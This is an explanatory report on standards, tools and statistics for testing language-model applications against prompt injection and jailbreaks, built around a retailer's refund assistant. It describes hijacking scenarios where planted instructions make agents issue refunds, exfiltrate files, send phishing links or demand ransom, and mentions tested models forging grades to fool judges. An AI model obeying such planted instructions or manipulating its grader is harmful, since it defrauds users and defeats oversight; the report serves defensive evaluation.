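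Some of this material came from volunteers. The OWASP AI Exchange aims "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", according to OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*. OWASP's experts can contribute to drafts through its liaison arrangements with standards bodies. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, belongs to the ISO/IEC working group and is a co-editor in the European one, according to OWASP's *Connect with us* page. Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, told the foundation's board that OWASP had succeeded in contributing the Exchange's framework to both texts.

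These accounts all come from OWASP, which has an interest in claiming credit, and they do not identify which passages the standards bodies adopted. The standards documents offer some support for them. ETSI cites the AI Exchange for ten of its 13 principles, including the one on testing. The European draft takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

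Because these texts share an origin, the retailer can use the Exchange's free procedures and expect them to fit the vocabulary of the formal standards. But agreement between the texts is weak evidence that they are right, since an attack missing from the Exchange may well be missing from the others too.

### Singapore and the World Digital Technology Academy

Singapore has published two voluntary documents that are more practical in tone. The Cyber Security Agency's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, from October 2024, cover a system's whole life and advise owners to start with a risk assessment. A companion guide collects measures that owners can choose from, including security testing. Together, the documents resemble ETSI's standard but contain recommendations instead of requirements.

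The Infocomm Media Development Authority, another Singaporean agency, wrote a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Its May 2025 consultation draft covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The draft deals with complete applications, so the retailer would test the assistant with its own system prompt and documents instead of relying on the supplier's results for the model. The retailer should also check the refund log, as in the AI Exchange's procedure for prompt injection.

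The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental body based in Geneva, tried to standardise the measurements themselves. In April 2024 it released two standards at an event alongside a United Nations meeting, though they are not UN standards. One follows a generative AI application layer by layer, from the choice of model through document retrieval to the actions of agents. The other is a method for testing language models, and it grades attacks by strength:

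| Level | Kind of attack | What the attacker has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Random | Random changes to the input |
| L2 | Blind-box | A chosen method, but no feedback from the model |
| L3 | Black-box | The model's responses |
| L4 | White-box | The model's internal details |

The levels make a result easier to interpret. For example, resistance to L1 attacks is very weak evidence that a model is secure, because a real attacker would at least read the model's replies and adjust.

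The method produces two figures, the attack success rate and the decline rate, which is the share of attacks that the model refuses. If testers send 200 attacks, of which 10 succeed, 150 meet a refusal and 40 produce a harmless answer, the attack success rate is 5 per cent and the decline rate is 75 per cent. A high decline rate can be misleading, because a model that refuses every request would score 100 per cent and be useless. The decline rate is also of little use to the retailer in the case of the planted complaint, since an assistant can ignore the instruction and answer the customer's question without refusing anything.

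The 2024 method predates most of today's agents and focuses on what a model writes. WDTA later added a standard on supply chains and, in 2025, one on testing a single agent while it runs. The retailer should consult the agent-testing standard for its refund tool.

### How specific is the duty to resist adversarial input?

All these bodies want AI systems to cope with input designed to mislead them. The table compares how far each text goes towards specifying a test for this.

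| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it says about adversarial input | Method or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary guidance | Evaluate and document security and resilience | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, and test before deployment | Left to a companion document |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law for high-risk systems, not yet applicable | Take appropriate measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes | Provider sets metrics and thresholds in advance |
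| AI Act, Article 55 | Law, in application | Carry out adversarial testing of the most powerful models | "Standardised" protocols, which the article does not name |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Choose relevant attacks, state the attacker's knowledge, then test | Acceptance criteria, in brief |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Standard that gives guidance | Understand, detect and mitigate evasion and prompt injection | None for testing |
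| Singapore's starter kit | Voluntary guidance | Test the application against adversarial prompts | Describes tests |
| WDTA's testing method | Standard from a private body | Attack the model at four levels of strength | Two measures |

If the retailer plants an instruction in a complaint and 4 of 200 attempts produce an unearned refund, it has to record this under NIST's framework. It is hard to say whether the assistant passes ETSI's standard, which requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Read strictly, this requirement would fail the assistant for a single unearned refund, along with almost any system built on a language model. Yet the same standard acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after a company applies controls. An assessor who reads the two provisions together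 would probably accept some successful attacks, but would have to decide how many.

If the assistant were a high-risk system under the AI Act, whether it passed would depend on the limit the retailer had set for itself. A rate of 2 per cent would pass with a limit of 5 per cent and fail with a limit of 1 per cent. Either way, an authority could ask whether the limit was appropriate to the assistant's purpose. WDTA's method would give the most informative description, with a rate and the strength of the attack, but it would not establish whether 2 per cent is acceptable.

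The wording also affects which attacks are covered. Article 15's phrase about inputs that cause a model to "make a mistake" comes from research on classifiers. It fits a disguised refund request sent to the fraud classifier, but it fits the planted complaint less well, because a model that follows an instruction is doing what it usually does. The article's broader language about outsiders altering a system's outputs should still cover the complaint. The European draft removes most of the doubt by defining direct and indirect prompt injection separately and giving generative models their own heading.

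### Should the rules prescribe the tests?

Leaving the methods open makes sense because attack techniques change in months, while a European standard takes years to write and a law takes even longer to amend. If lawmakers had listed the required attacks in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, they would very likely have focused on classifiers and omitted indirect prompt injection. Suppliers could also train their models to pass a fixed list of tests, and attackers could get around that training by changing their wording.

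No single test would suit every system either. The retailer can test its fraud classifier with thousands of slightly altered versions of a request, but its refund tool needs permission tests, and a medical device might need neither. A small company with a harmless internal search tool should not have to pay for the red team that a bank needs.

The objection to an open duty is that it is hard to enforce and easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose two retailers each report that they tested for prompt injection and found no successful attacks, but one made 15 attempts and the other 300. If the attempts are independent, the first retailer can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate of successful attacks is below about 18 per cent, while the second can be equally confident that its rate is below about 1 per cent. Both can say "tested before deployment", although the first spent less money on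 testing. Customers, regulators and honest competitors can't tell the difference.

An open-ended duty to test also gives a careful company little protection, because if an attack succeeds, an authority can later say the company should have tried it. A company that follows a detailed method at least knows beforehand what others expect of it.

Rules can leave the choice of attacks open and still specify what a company has to report, so the two sides are closer than they seem. A standard could require every claim of robustness to state the attacker's goal and access, the number of attempts and successes, the versions tested and the limit set in advance. These requirements would still apply when someone invents a new attack, and they would reveal that the retailer tried only 15 times. The European draft has headings for several of these items, and ETSI could put them in TS 104 216, which it can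 revise without changing the standard itself.

Reporting rules would still let the company choose the limit. This is reasonable for small refunds, since the retailer bears most of the loss and can work out what it can afford. It is much less reasonable when the harm falls on someone else, such as a customer whose address the assistant reveals or an applicant who is refused credit by a manipulated system. A regulator then has a stronger reason to set the limit itself.

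## Which tools run the tests, and what do their scores mean?

Testers use programs to send the attacks, collect the responses and count the successes, because planting a complaint 200 times by hand would take days. Free, open-source examples include garak, PyRIT, Inspect and Moonshot. They can all produce a success or failure rate, but that rate depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test.

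### The parts of an automated test

An automated test has an attack generator, a target, a judge and a report. The generator, which supplies the inputs, may be a fixed list of prompts, a program that rewrites them, or a second language model that reads each reply and writes the next attempt. The target receives the inputs and may be the rented model alone or the retailer's complete assistant. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send attacks to the application's interface rather than directly to the model, so that the attacks pass through the same filters as in live use.

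The judge decides whether each attack worked. It can be a search for a particular word, a check of the refund log, a person or another language model. The report then adds up the verdicts. The four tools use different names for these parts:

| Part | garak | PyRIT | Inspect | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Probe | Technique, with converters that rewrite prompts | Dataset, plus any attack code the tester adds | Dataset or attack module |
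| Target | Generator | Target | Model or agent that the solver runs | Endpoint |
| Judge | Detector | Scorer | Scorer | Metric |
| Report | Failure rate for each probe and detector | Attack results, with the judge's accuracy if known | Rates, margins of error and full transcripts | Scores for each set of tests |

The word "generator" is confusing in garak, where it means the target, because that is the part that generates text.

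### Four tools

NVIDIA and community volunteers maintain garak, a command-line program that had reached version 0.15.0 by June 2026. It comes with a large set of ready-made attacks, called probes. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the program runs every probe unless the tester selects some, and by default it collects ten responses to each prompt. The probes test for prompt injection, jailbreaks and training data leaks, but also for invented facts and toxic language, so a total score across all of them would combine security with quality.

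The program marks a probe as failed if any response was bad, so one bad response in 840 gets the same label as 800. The tester has to look at the rate beside the label to see the difference. The accompanying fraction counts good responses, so "836/840" means four failures.

The retailer could connect garak to its assistant through a web interface, but garak's detectors examine the text the assistant returns, so the retailer would have to write its own check of the refund log.

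PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which uses it in its own work. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and Python components for building new attacks. The tool can also operate a website through a browser, so the retailer could test the same chat window that customers use. It is particularly suited to attacks that develop over a conversation, in which an attacking model adjusts each message to the last reply. These attacks can cost more than sending a fixed list of prompts, because each attempt may need several calls to the attacking model and the judge.

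PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, and the tool had reached version 1.2.1 by early December. The consultancy Rubinlake warns in its assessment, *PyRIT*, that version 1.0.0 dropped compatibility with older scripts and changed how the tool stores conversations. A retailer that moves its tests to the new version should rerun an old attack on an unchanged system before comparing this year's rates with last year's. Rubinlake also advises against letting PyRIT automatically block a software release, because the tool's verdicts can change from run to run. It suggests nightly or pre-release tests, with a security engineer reviewing the findings.

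Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops it with Meridian Labs. The *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each one, and a scorer. For the planted complaint, the dataset would hold the different wordings, the solver would run the assistant and the scorer would read the refund log. Inspect can confine an agent to an isolated environment and stop it after a set number of messages or a set cost.

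A tester can start from more than 200 existing evaluations. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer of the collection, so the framework and the evaluations have separate version numbers. Both numbers matter because the framework changes quickly. The release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows ten releases in September, the last on the 26th.

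Moonshot belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up. The tool combines fixed benchmarks with red teaming and has a web interface, so a tester needs less programming than with Inspect. A "recipe" pairs a dataset with a metric, and a "cookbook" groups several recipes. For red teaming, a tester can send the same prompt to several systems and compare their answers, or let an attack module produce variations of the prompt.

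Garak takes the least preparation for a first look at a rented model. PyRIT is better for simulating attackers who persist through a conversation, and Inspect is better for testing agents whose actions need checking. None of them includes a test for unearned refunds, so the retailer will have to define one whichever tool it uses.

### When a language model is the judge

PyRIT originally judged responses by searching for text. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) gives the example of looking for the word "Sorry" as a sign that a model had refused. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but a model can apologise and then give the forbidden answer. Microsoft therefore began to use language models as judges, but they flagged replies that were off topic or merely sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording.

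To measure these errors, Microsoft's red team and outside experts collected several hundred pairs of prompts and responses. People graded each pair by the same rubric as the automated judge, and Microsoft compared the two sets of grades. For true-or-false verdicts, the measures include accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the human ones. For grades on a scale, Microsoft calculates the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade.

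Microsoft found that a judge's name was not enough to identify it, because the underlying model, its instructions, the rubric and the amount of randomness in its answers can change the verdicts. PyRIT therefore calculates an identifier from the settings that matter and stores the accuracy figures under it. When a tester runs an attack with a configuration that Microsoft has already evaluated, those figures appear beside the result. If the retailer switches to a cheaper judging model, it can run the new judge on the same human-graded examples to measure how much accuracy it has lost.

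Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low attack success rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. An invented judge recognises 90 per cent of the real successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures. It flags 18 successes and 49 failures, a total of 67, and reports a rate of 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. In general:

Measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

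If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can run backwards:

True rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2 per cent. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in this test as on the human-graded examples. They may differ if, say, an attack produces unusually polite answers. It is safer for people to review all 67 flagged responses and a random sample of the others. Reviewing only the flagged ones would remove the 49 false alarms but would not find the two successes that the judge missed.

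In PyRIT, an attack that unfolds over several turns ends as soon as the judge declares success. If that verdict is a false alarm on the third message, the tester never learns whether the fifth would have worked. If the tester later corrects the verdict and counts the attack as a failure, the assistant will look more resistant than the test showed. The tester should resume the conversation or leave it out of the count.

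The tested model's response could also manipulate the judge's grading, for example by including a forged grade or an instruction to the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* describes Inspect's precautions. The software accepts only the last grade in the judge's answer and marks the start and end of each field with a random code. It creates the code after the tested model has finished its response, so the model cannot forge a marker with the right code. These measures make manipulation harder but may not prevent it.

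Unless the tester names another judge, Inspect's ready-made model graders use the model under test to grade its own answers, a default that is easy to overlook. A model that failed to detect a harmful request may well miss the harm in its response too. Testers can instead choose a different model or a panel, in which a grade needs the votes of more than half the judges. If one judge in a panel of three gives an unreadable answer, the other two must agree, or the attempt has no score.

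Attempts without a score can bias the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect leaves them out when it calculates a rate. If the retailer made 200 attempts, of which 4 succeeded and 20 had no score, the reported rate would be 4 in 180, or 2.2 per cent. But if all 20 were successes that the judge failed to score, the real rate would be 24 in 200, or 12 per cent. Somebody should read those 20 attempts before anyone relies on the lower figure.

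Inspect can also measure how much several judges agree beyond chance. High agreement shows that they apply the rubric consistently, but they could all be missing the same disguised harm. The retailer can check its refund log for unearned refunds without using a judge, but it needs one for questions such as whether an answer about a power tool is dangerous.

### Two benchmarks

AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in the data an agent reads can make it do something its user did not ask for. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released it in 2024. The agent works in simulated environments for office tasks, banking, travel and workplace messaging. In each test, the user asks for an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and a message or document the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money elsewhere.

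The original version has 97 user tasks across four environments and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The banking environment, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 test cases. The four environments have 629 cases in total. A later version with more attacker goals has 949 cases, so rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check the simulated environment after each run and determine whether the user's task is complete and whether the attacker's goal has been met. This produces three measures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when it isn't under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, and the attack success rate. The retailer needs measures similar to the first two because they reveal when an agent resists attacks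 only because it hardly does anything.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported using AgentDojo to test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases, and the strongest new attack that the testers developed succeeded in 81 per cent. Newer models have since replaced that one, so neither figure describes a current system, but the comparison is still useful because the model was the same in both results. A supplier that ran only the older attacks would have reported a much lower success rate for attackers.

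The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much jailbreaks reduce a model's share of safe responses. MLCommons calls this drop the resilience gap. The benchmark sends a model hazardous requests in plain form, then again using known jailbreak techniques, and a judge decides whether each response is safe. The first draft, version 0.5, appeared in October 2025. In the first results, the gap averaged about 20 percentage points for text models.

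The gap needs to be read with the two rates behind it. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 99 per cent of plain requests and 85 per cent of jailbreaks, while another does so for 70 and 65 per cent. The second model has the smaller gap, 5 points instead of 14, but it is less safe on both.

The MLCommons benchmark is relevant to the dangerous answer about a power tool, and AgentDojo is relevant to the planted complaint. Either could help the retailer choose between two rented models, but the retailer would still need to test the assistant itself.

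### Why two attack success rates may not be comparable

The choice of attacks often has the largest effect on a score, as the AgentDojo results show. The attacks' age, language and number of techniques all matter, as does whether they are tailored to the system being tested. If the retailer tests only a general instruction to reveal a secret, it learns little about how its system would handle an instruction that resembles a note from its returns department. The choice of attacks can also favour a weaker model. In an early comparison by NVIDIA, a ChatGPT model was much more vulnerable to attacks in encoded text than an older and simpler model, which may have resisted partly because it could not decode the instructions.

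The number of attempts at each goal affects both the score and what it means. Suppose a tester makes 4 attempts at each of 50 attacker goals. If 12 of the 200 attempts succeed and between them achieve 10 different goals, the success rate is 6 per cent per attempt and 20 per cent per goal. A report could call either figure the attack success rate.

Inspect can calculate both kinds of result, but its labels are easy to misread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* includes one measure for the probability that at least one of several attempts is "correct" and another for the probability that all of them are. If the tester defines "correct" as resisting the attack, the first measure makes the assistant look much safer than it is. An assistant that resists 98 per cent of independent attempts will almost certainly resist at least one of five. The retailer needs to know the probability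 that it resists all five, which is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent.

The system prompt can also raise or lower the rate. A supplier may test its model without one, whereas the retailer's prompt tells the model to be helpful about refunds, which might make an injected refund request seem more normal. Another company using the same model with a prompt that forbids all payments might report a much lower rate.

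A score also depends on which defences are in place. Suppose a model on its own follows 20 per cent of the planted instructions it receives. If a filter stops three-quarters of those instructions before they reach the model, the rate for the complete system might be 5 per cent. That lower figure assumes that the instructions the filter misses are no more effective than those it stops.

The judge can make a difference of the same size, as when a true rate of 2 per cent becomes 6.7. It can also hide much of an improvement. The same invented judge would give a system with a true rate of 4 per cent a score of 8.4 per cent, so a repair that halved the true success rate from 4 to 2 per cent would appear to reduce it by only about a fifth. A team comparing two versions of its assistant should keep the judge fixed or regrade the old responses with the new judge.

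### What repeated attempts show

If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent and n is 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so an attack that rarely works in a single test is more likely than not to work at least once for somebody who can try it a hundred times.

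The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. Suppose the retailer makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. To find the highest success rate reasonably compatible with that result, the tester looks for the value of p at which 100 failures in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

If none of 100 attacks on an assistant succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound. If the true rate were 3 per cent, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 3 per cent.

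When some attempts succeed, the report should give a range as well as a rate. The UK AI Security Institute recommends the Wilson interval for success-or-failure results because it works well for small samples and for rates near zero. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.8 to 5.0 per cent for 4 successes in 200 attempts, and about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent for 10 in 200. These intervals overlap, and by the usual statistical conventions a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. For no successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval ends at 3.7 per cent instead of 3 because it is a two-sided approximation, while the earlier bound is one-sided.

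All these calculations assume that test results are independent, but in automated tests they often aren't. With garak's default settings, for example, 840 responses would come from only 84 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester also removes the model's randomness, ten repeats of a prompt may provide little more information than one.

Suppose the retailer tries 10 wordings, runs each 10 times and sees no successes. If repeats of a wording always have the same outcome, it has 10 independent results rather than 100, so the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of 3 per cent. The true bound is usually somewhere between the two. Inspect can allow for related attempts by grouping them when it calculates the margin of error. This doesn't help when every attempt fails, because the results don't vary and so can't be used to estimate how closely the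 attempts are related. More wordings would then be more useful than more repeats.

An average can also hide one very effective attack. Suppose 200 attempts consist of 20 wordings with 10 runs each, and all 4 successes come from the same wording. The overall success rate is 2 per cent, but that wording worked in 4 of its 10 runs. An attacker who finds it has roughly a 40 per cent chance on each attempt, though 10 runs are too few for a precise estimate. The retailer should report the results for each wording internally and test the most successful one again.

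The opposite error is to overestimate how much repetition helps an attacker. When testers at the US AI Safety Institute repeated their attacks up to 25 times, the average success rate across several attacker goals rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt at every goal had had an independent 57 per cent chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. Repetition added less than the formula predicts because some goals were evidently much harder than others. A single average for p cannot describe both an easy goal and one that the agent nearly always resists.

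The probability can also change during an attack. Attackers who learn from each failure may do better on later attempts. But the retailer might close an account after three suspicious complaints, so an attacker would need new accounts to reach the hundredth attempt. Testers should calculate risk for the number of attempts an attacker could really make, and check that the supplier did not change the model during the test.

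### The minimum a report should state

A reader needs enough information to know what the rate measures and to repeat the test. The table shows an invented entry for the retailer's assistant.

| Item | What the retailer might report |
|---|---|
| System and date | The assistant on 1 December, with the exact model version, system prompt, document store and refund permissions |
| Defences | Input filter on; refund approval required above £50 |
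| Attacker's goal and access | Obtain a refund on an ineligible order, using one customer account and the public complaints form |
| Attack set | 20 wordings, tailored to refunds, with their source and version |
| Attempts | 10 runs per wording, each with one planted complaint and one customer question |
| Tool and settings | Inspect 0.3.271, with the model's usual randomness |
| Judge | Refund log, with a person checking every payment; no language model |
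| Result | 4 payments in 200 attempts, or 2%; no attempts without a score |
| Uncertainty | 0.8% to 5.0% if attempts are independent; all 4 successes came from one wording |
| Normal use | 94 of 100 legitimate refund requests handled correctly with the same settings |
| Limit set beforehand | No more than 1%, so the assistant did not meet it |

If a language model had judged the responses, the entry would also need that model's version, instructions and measured error rates. A public report can leave out the wording of the attacks, because fraudsters could use it, but the retailer should keep it for the retest.

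## Do good test results mean a system can withstand attackers?

A test result covers only the attacks the testers tried. If 4 of 200 planted complaints produce a refund, the retailer knows roughly how its assistant handles those 20 wordings, but the next fraudster will write new ones. Researchers have measured how much this matters by having new attackers target models that had already done well in tests.

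### New attacks on a well-tested model

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an AgentDojo test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, but new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11 to 81 per cent, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

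CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. They tested the attacks on office tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well just because its wording suited the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments, which the team had not designed them for. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the target system.

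Claude 3.5 Sonnet really had improved on its predecessor, but mainly against attacks that people already knew.

CAISI also gave the agent's attackers more dangerous goals than AgentDojo's own, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing tailored phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. CAISI's test of repeated attempts, in which the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, covered five goals that differed greatly in potential harm, including sending a harmless email and copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A low success rate for the ransom attack could matter more than a high one for the harmless email, so CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately.

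CAISI continued this work in January 2026, when it asked companies and researchers how to measure the security of agents (CAISI, 2026). The request suggests that the US government did not yet have a settled method. CAISI also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them easier to hijack than leading American ones, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. However, the model that attackers broke most often in that competition was Google's, which complicates the comparison between countries.

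### Two competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack anonymised models for prize money. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the two discussed here. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, held in late 2025.

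| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Kind of attack | Typed into the chat or hidden in data | Hidden in data only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its rules | The agent did the harmful thing and, in most scenarios, its reply gave no sign of it |

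In both, participants broke every model. In the first, hidden instructions had an average success rate of 27.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for typed ones. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an unearned refund, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. A retailer that tested only its chat window would have tried only the less successful kind of attack.

Zou and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing successes by user sessions instead of attempts, so the figures look inconsistent with the table, where about 3.4 per cent of attempts in the first competition succeeded. They may also have counted too many attacks as successes. An automated judge decided each case first, and experts at the UK institute heard appeals, but participants were unlikely to appeal against their own successes. The researchers applied a stricter judge before turning the best attacks into a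 benchmark.

In the second competition, the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants also successfully attacked Meta's SecAlign-70B, which came out of research on training models to resist prompt injection. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

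These rates count an attack as successful only if the model's reply hides it, so they understate how often the retailer would lose money. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but its reply often revealed what it had done. The retailer loses the money in either case, though a reply that reveals the action might help it notice sooner.

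Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how often a single-turn attack works. The participants had advantages a fraudster would lack. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. However, other attackers can do better, so a company that treats the human results as its worst case can badly underestimate its risk. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a model it trained to carry out attacks, on an internal copy of the competition. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers.

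Even with human attackers, test results depend partly on chance. The most widely effective attack in the second competition was a template that worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions came from a single participant, without whom the competition might have missed the attack.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection. The report also describes a newer three-week contest against production agents, the complete products that customers use. That contest should be closer to the retailer's situation than a test of a bare model in a simulated office. The report gives CAISI's latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

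### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

The competitions suggest that some, but not all, attacks written for one model also work on others, so testers could reuse some attacks instead of starting again with every new model. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the first competition by its lead author, puts the share of attacks that transfer at 15 to 50 per cent, depending on the model.

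Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition and reran them on every model. Attacks mostly transferred from models that were harder to break to models that were easier to break. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

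The origin of a downloaded set of attacks matters at least as much as its size. The researchers kept most of their attacks private to prevent misuse, and published 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A retailer that tried those 95 on one of those closed models could expect a nearly perfect result, because the researchers had chosen attacks that fail there.

Opus 4.5 also has several different failure rates, which can all be correct because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. It failed in 0.5 per cent of attempts in the competition, which included clumsy attacks by beginners, and in 2.5 per cent when all the attacks had already worked on some model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten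 and 63 per cent with a hundred. As in CAISI's test, repetition helped attackers less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 contains four sets of results. The test conditions differ from set to set and from those in the competitions.

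| Test | Who attacked | Attempts | Protection around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second competition | 464 people, working on the models directly | About 272,000 in all | Off, at the organisers' request |
| Anthropic: recorded attacks | Nobody new; 1,130 attacks from a 2026 round of the competition | Up to 15 | Off for Claude |
| Anthropic: coding | Software that had practised the same scenarios on earlier models | 200 per scenario | Off, then on |
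| Anthropic: computer use | Software that had practised on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off, then on |
| Anthropic: browser | Professional red teamers | 10 per scenario | Off, then on |

The main difference is that the first of Anthropic's tests uses recorded attacks, which cannot change in response to the model and were not written for Opus 5. Participants in a competition can watch a model fail or refuse and then try something else. Anthropic made the test harder by selecting attacks that had carried over well between models, but it still measures how well old attacks work on a new model, as does the 11 per cent figure from CAISI's experiment. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports results from adaptive attackers.

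Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero by adapting their attacks to each defence. Both Anthropic and Dziemian and colleagues cite this research.

On the recorded attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Anthropic ran its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra protection, so the conditions didn't obviously favour Claude. But Anthropic chose the test, and developers who take part in the competitions receive the attacks that worked on their own models, which may explain some of a later model's resistance to similar attacks.

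The four tests also disagree about which of Anthropic's models is the safest. These are the results without extra protection:

| Model | Recorded attacks: at least one success in 15 | Coding: successful attempts | Computer use: successful attempts | Browser: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
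| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four on recorded attacks and best in the browser. Mythos 5 came second on recorded attacks, but nearly a third of attack attempts against it in the browser succeeded. Anyone using the first column to choose a model for a browser agent would have ranked these two in the wrong order. The retailer's assistant reads complaints and calls a refund tool, so none of the columns quite matches how it is used.

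The averages also don't show where the failures occurred. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, about 7 or 8 in every 100 attempts succeeded.

OpenAI's results show a similar disagreement. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed in about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions, Sol did slightly worse than its sister models, with a failure rate of 3.77 per cent against 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. It did clearly better than both on Anthropic's recorded attacks, with a rate of 20.0 per cent against 30.4 for Terra and 43.9 for Luna. OpenAI has since described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol, but a buyer would need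 to know which kind of test that claim refers to.

Comparing developers is harder still because they do not publish the same measurements. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that both the documents and the tests behind them differed. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that even the choice between a single message and a longer conversation changed the ranking of the models they tested. Cisco sells AI security products, but its finding fits the reversals in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures.

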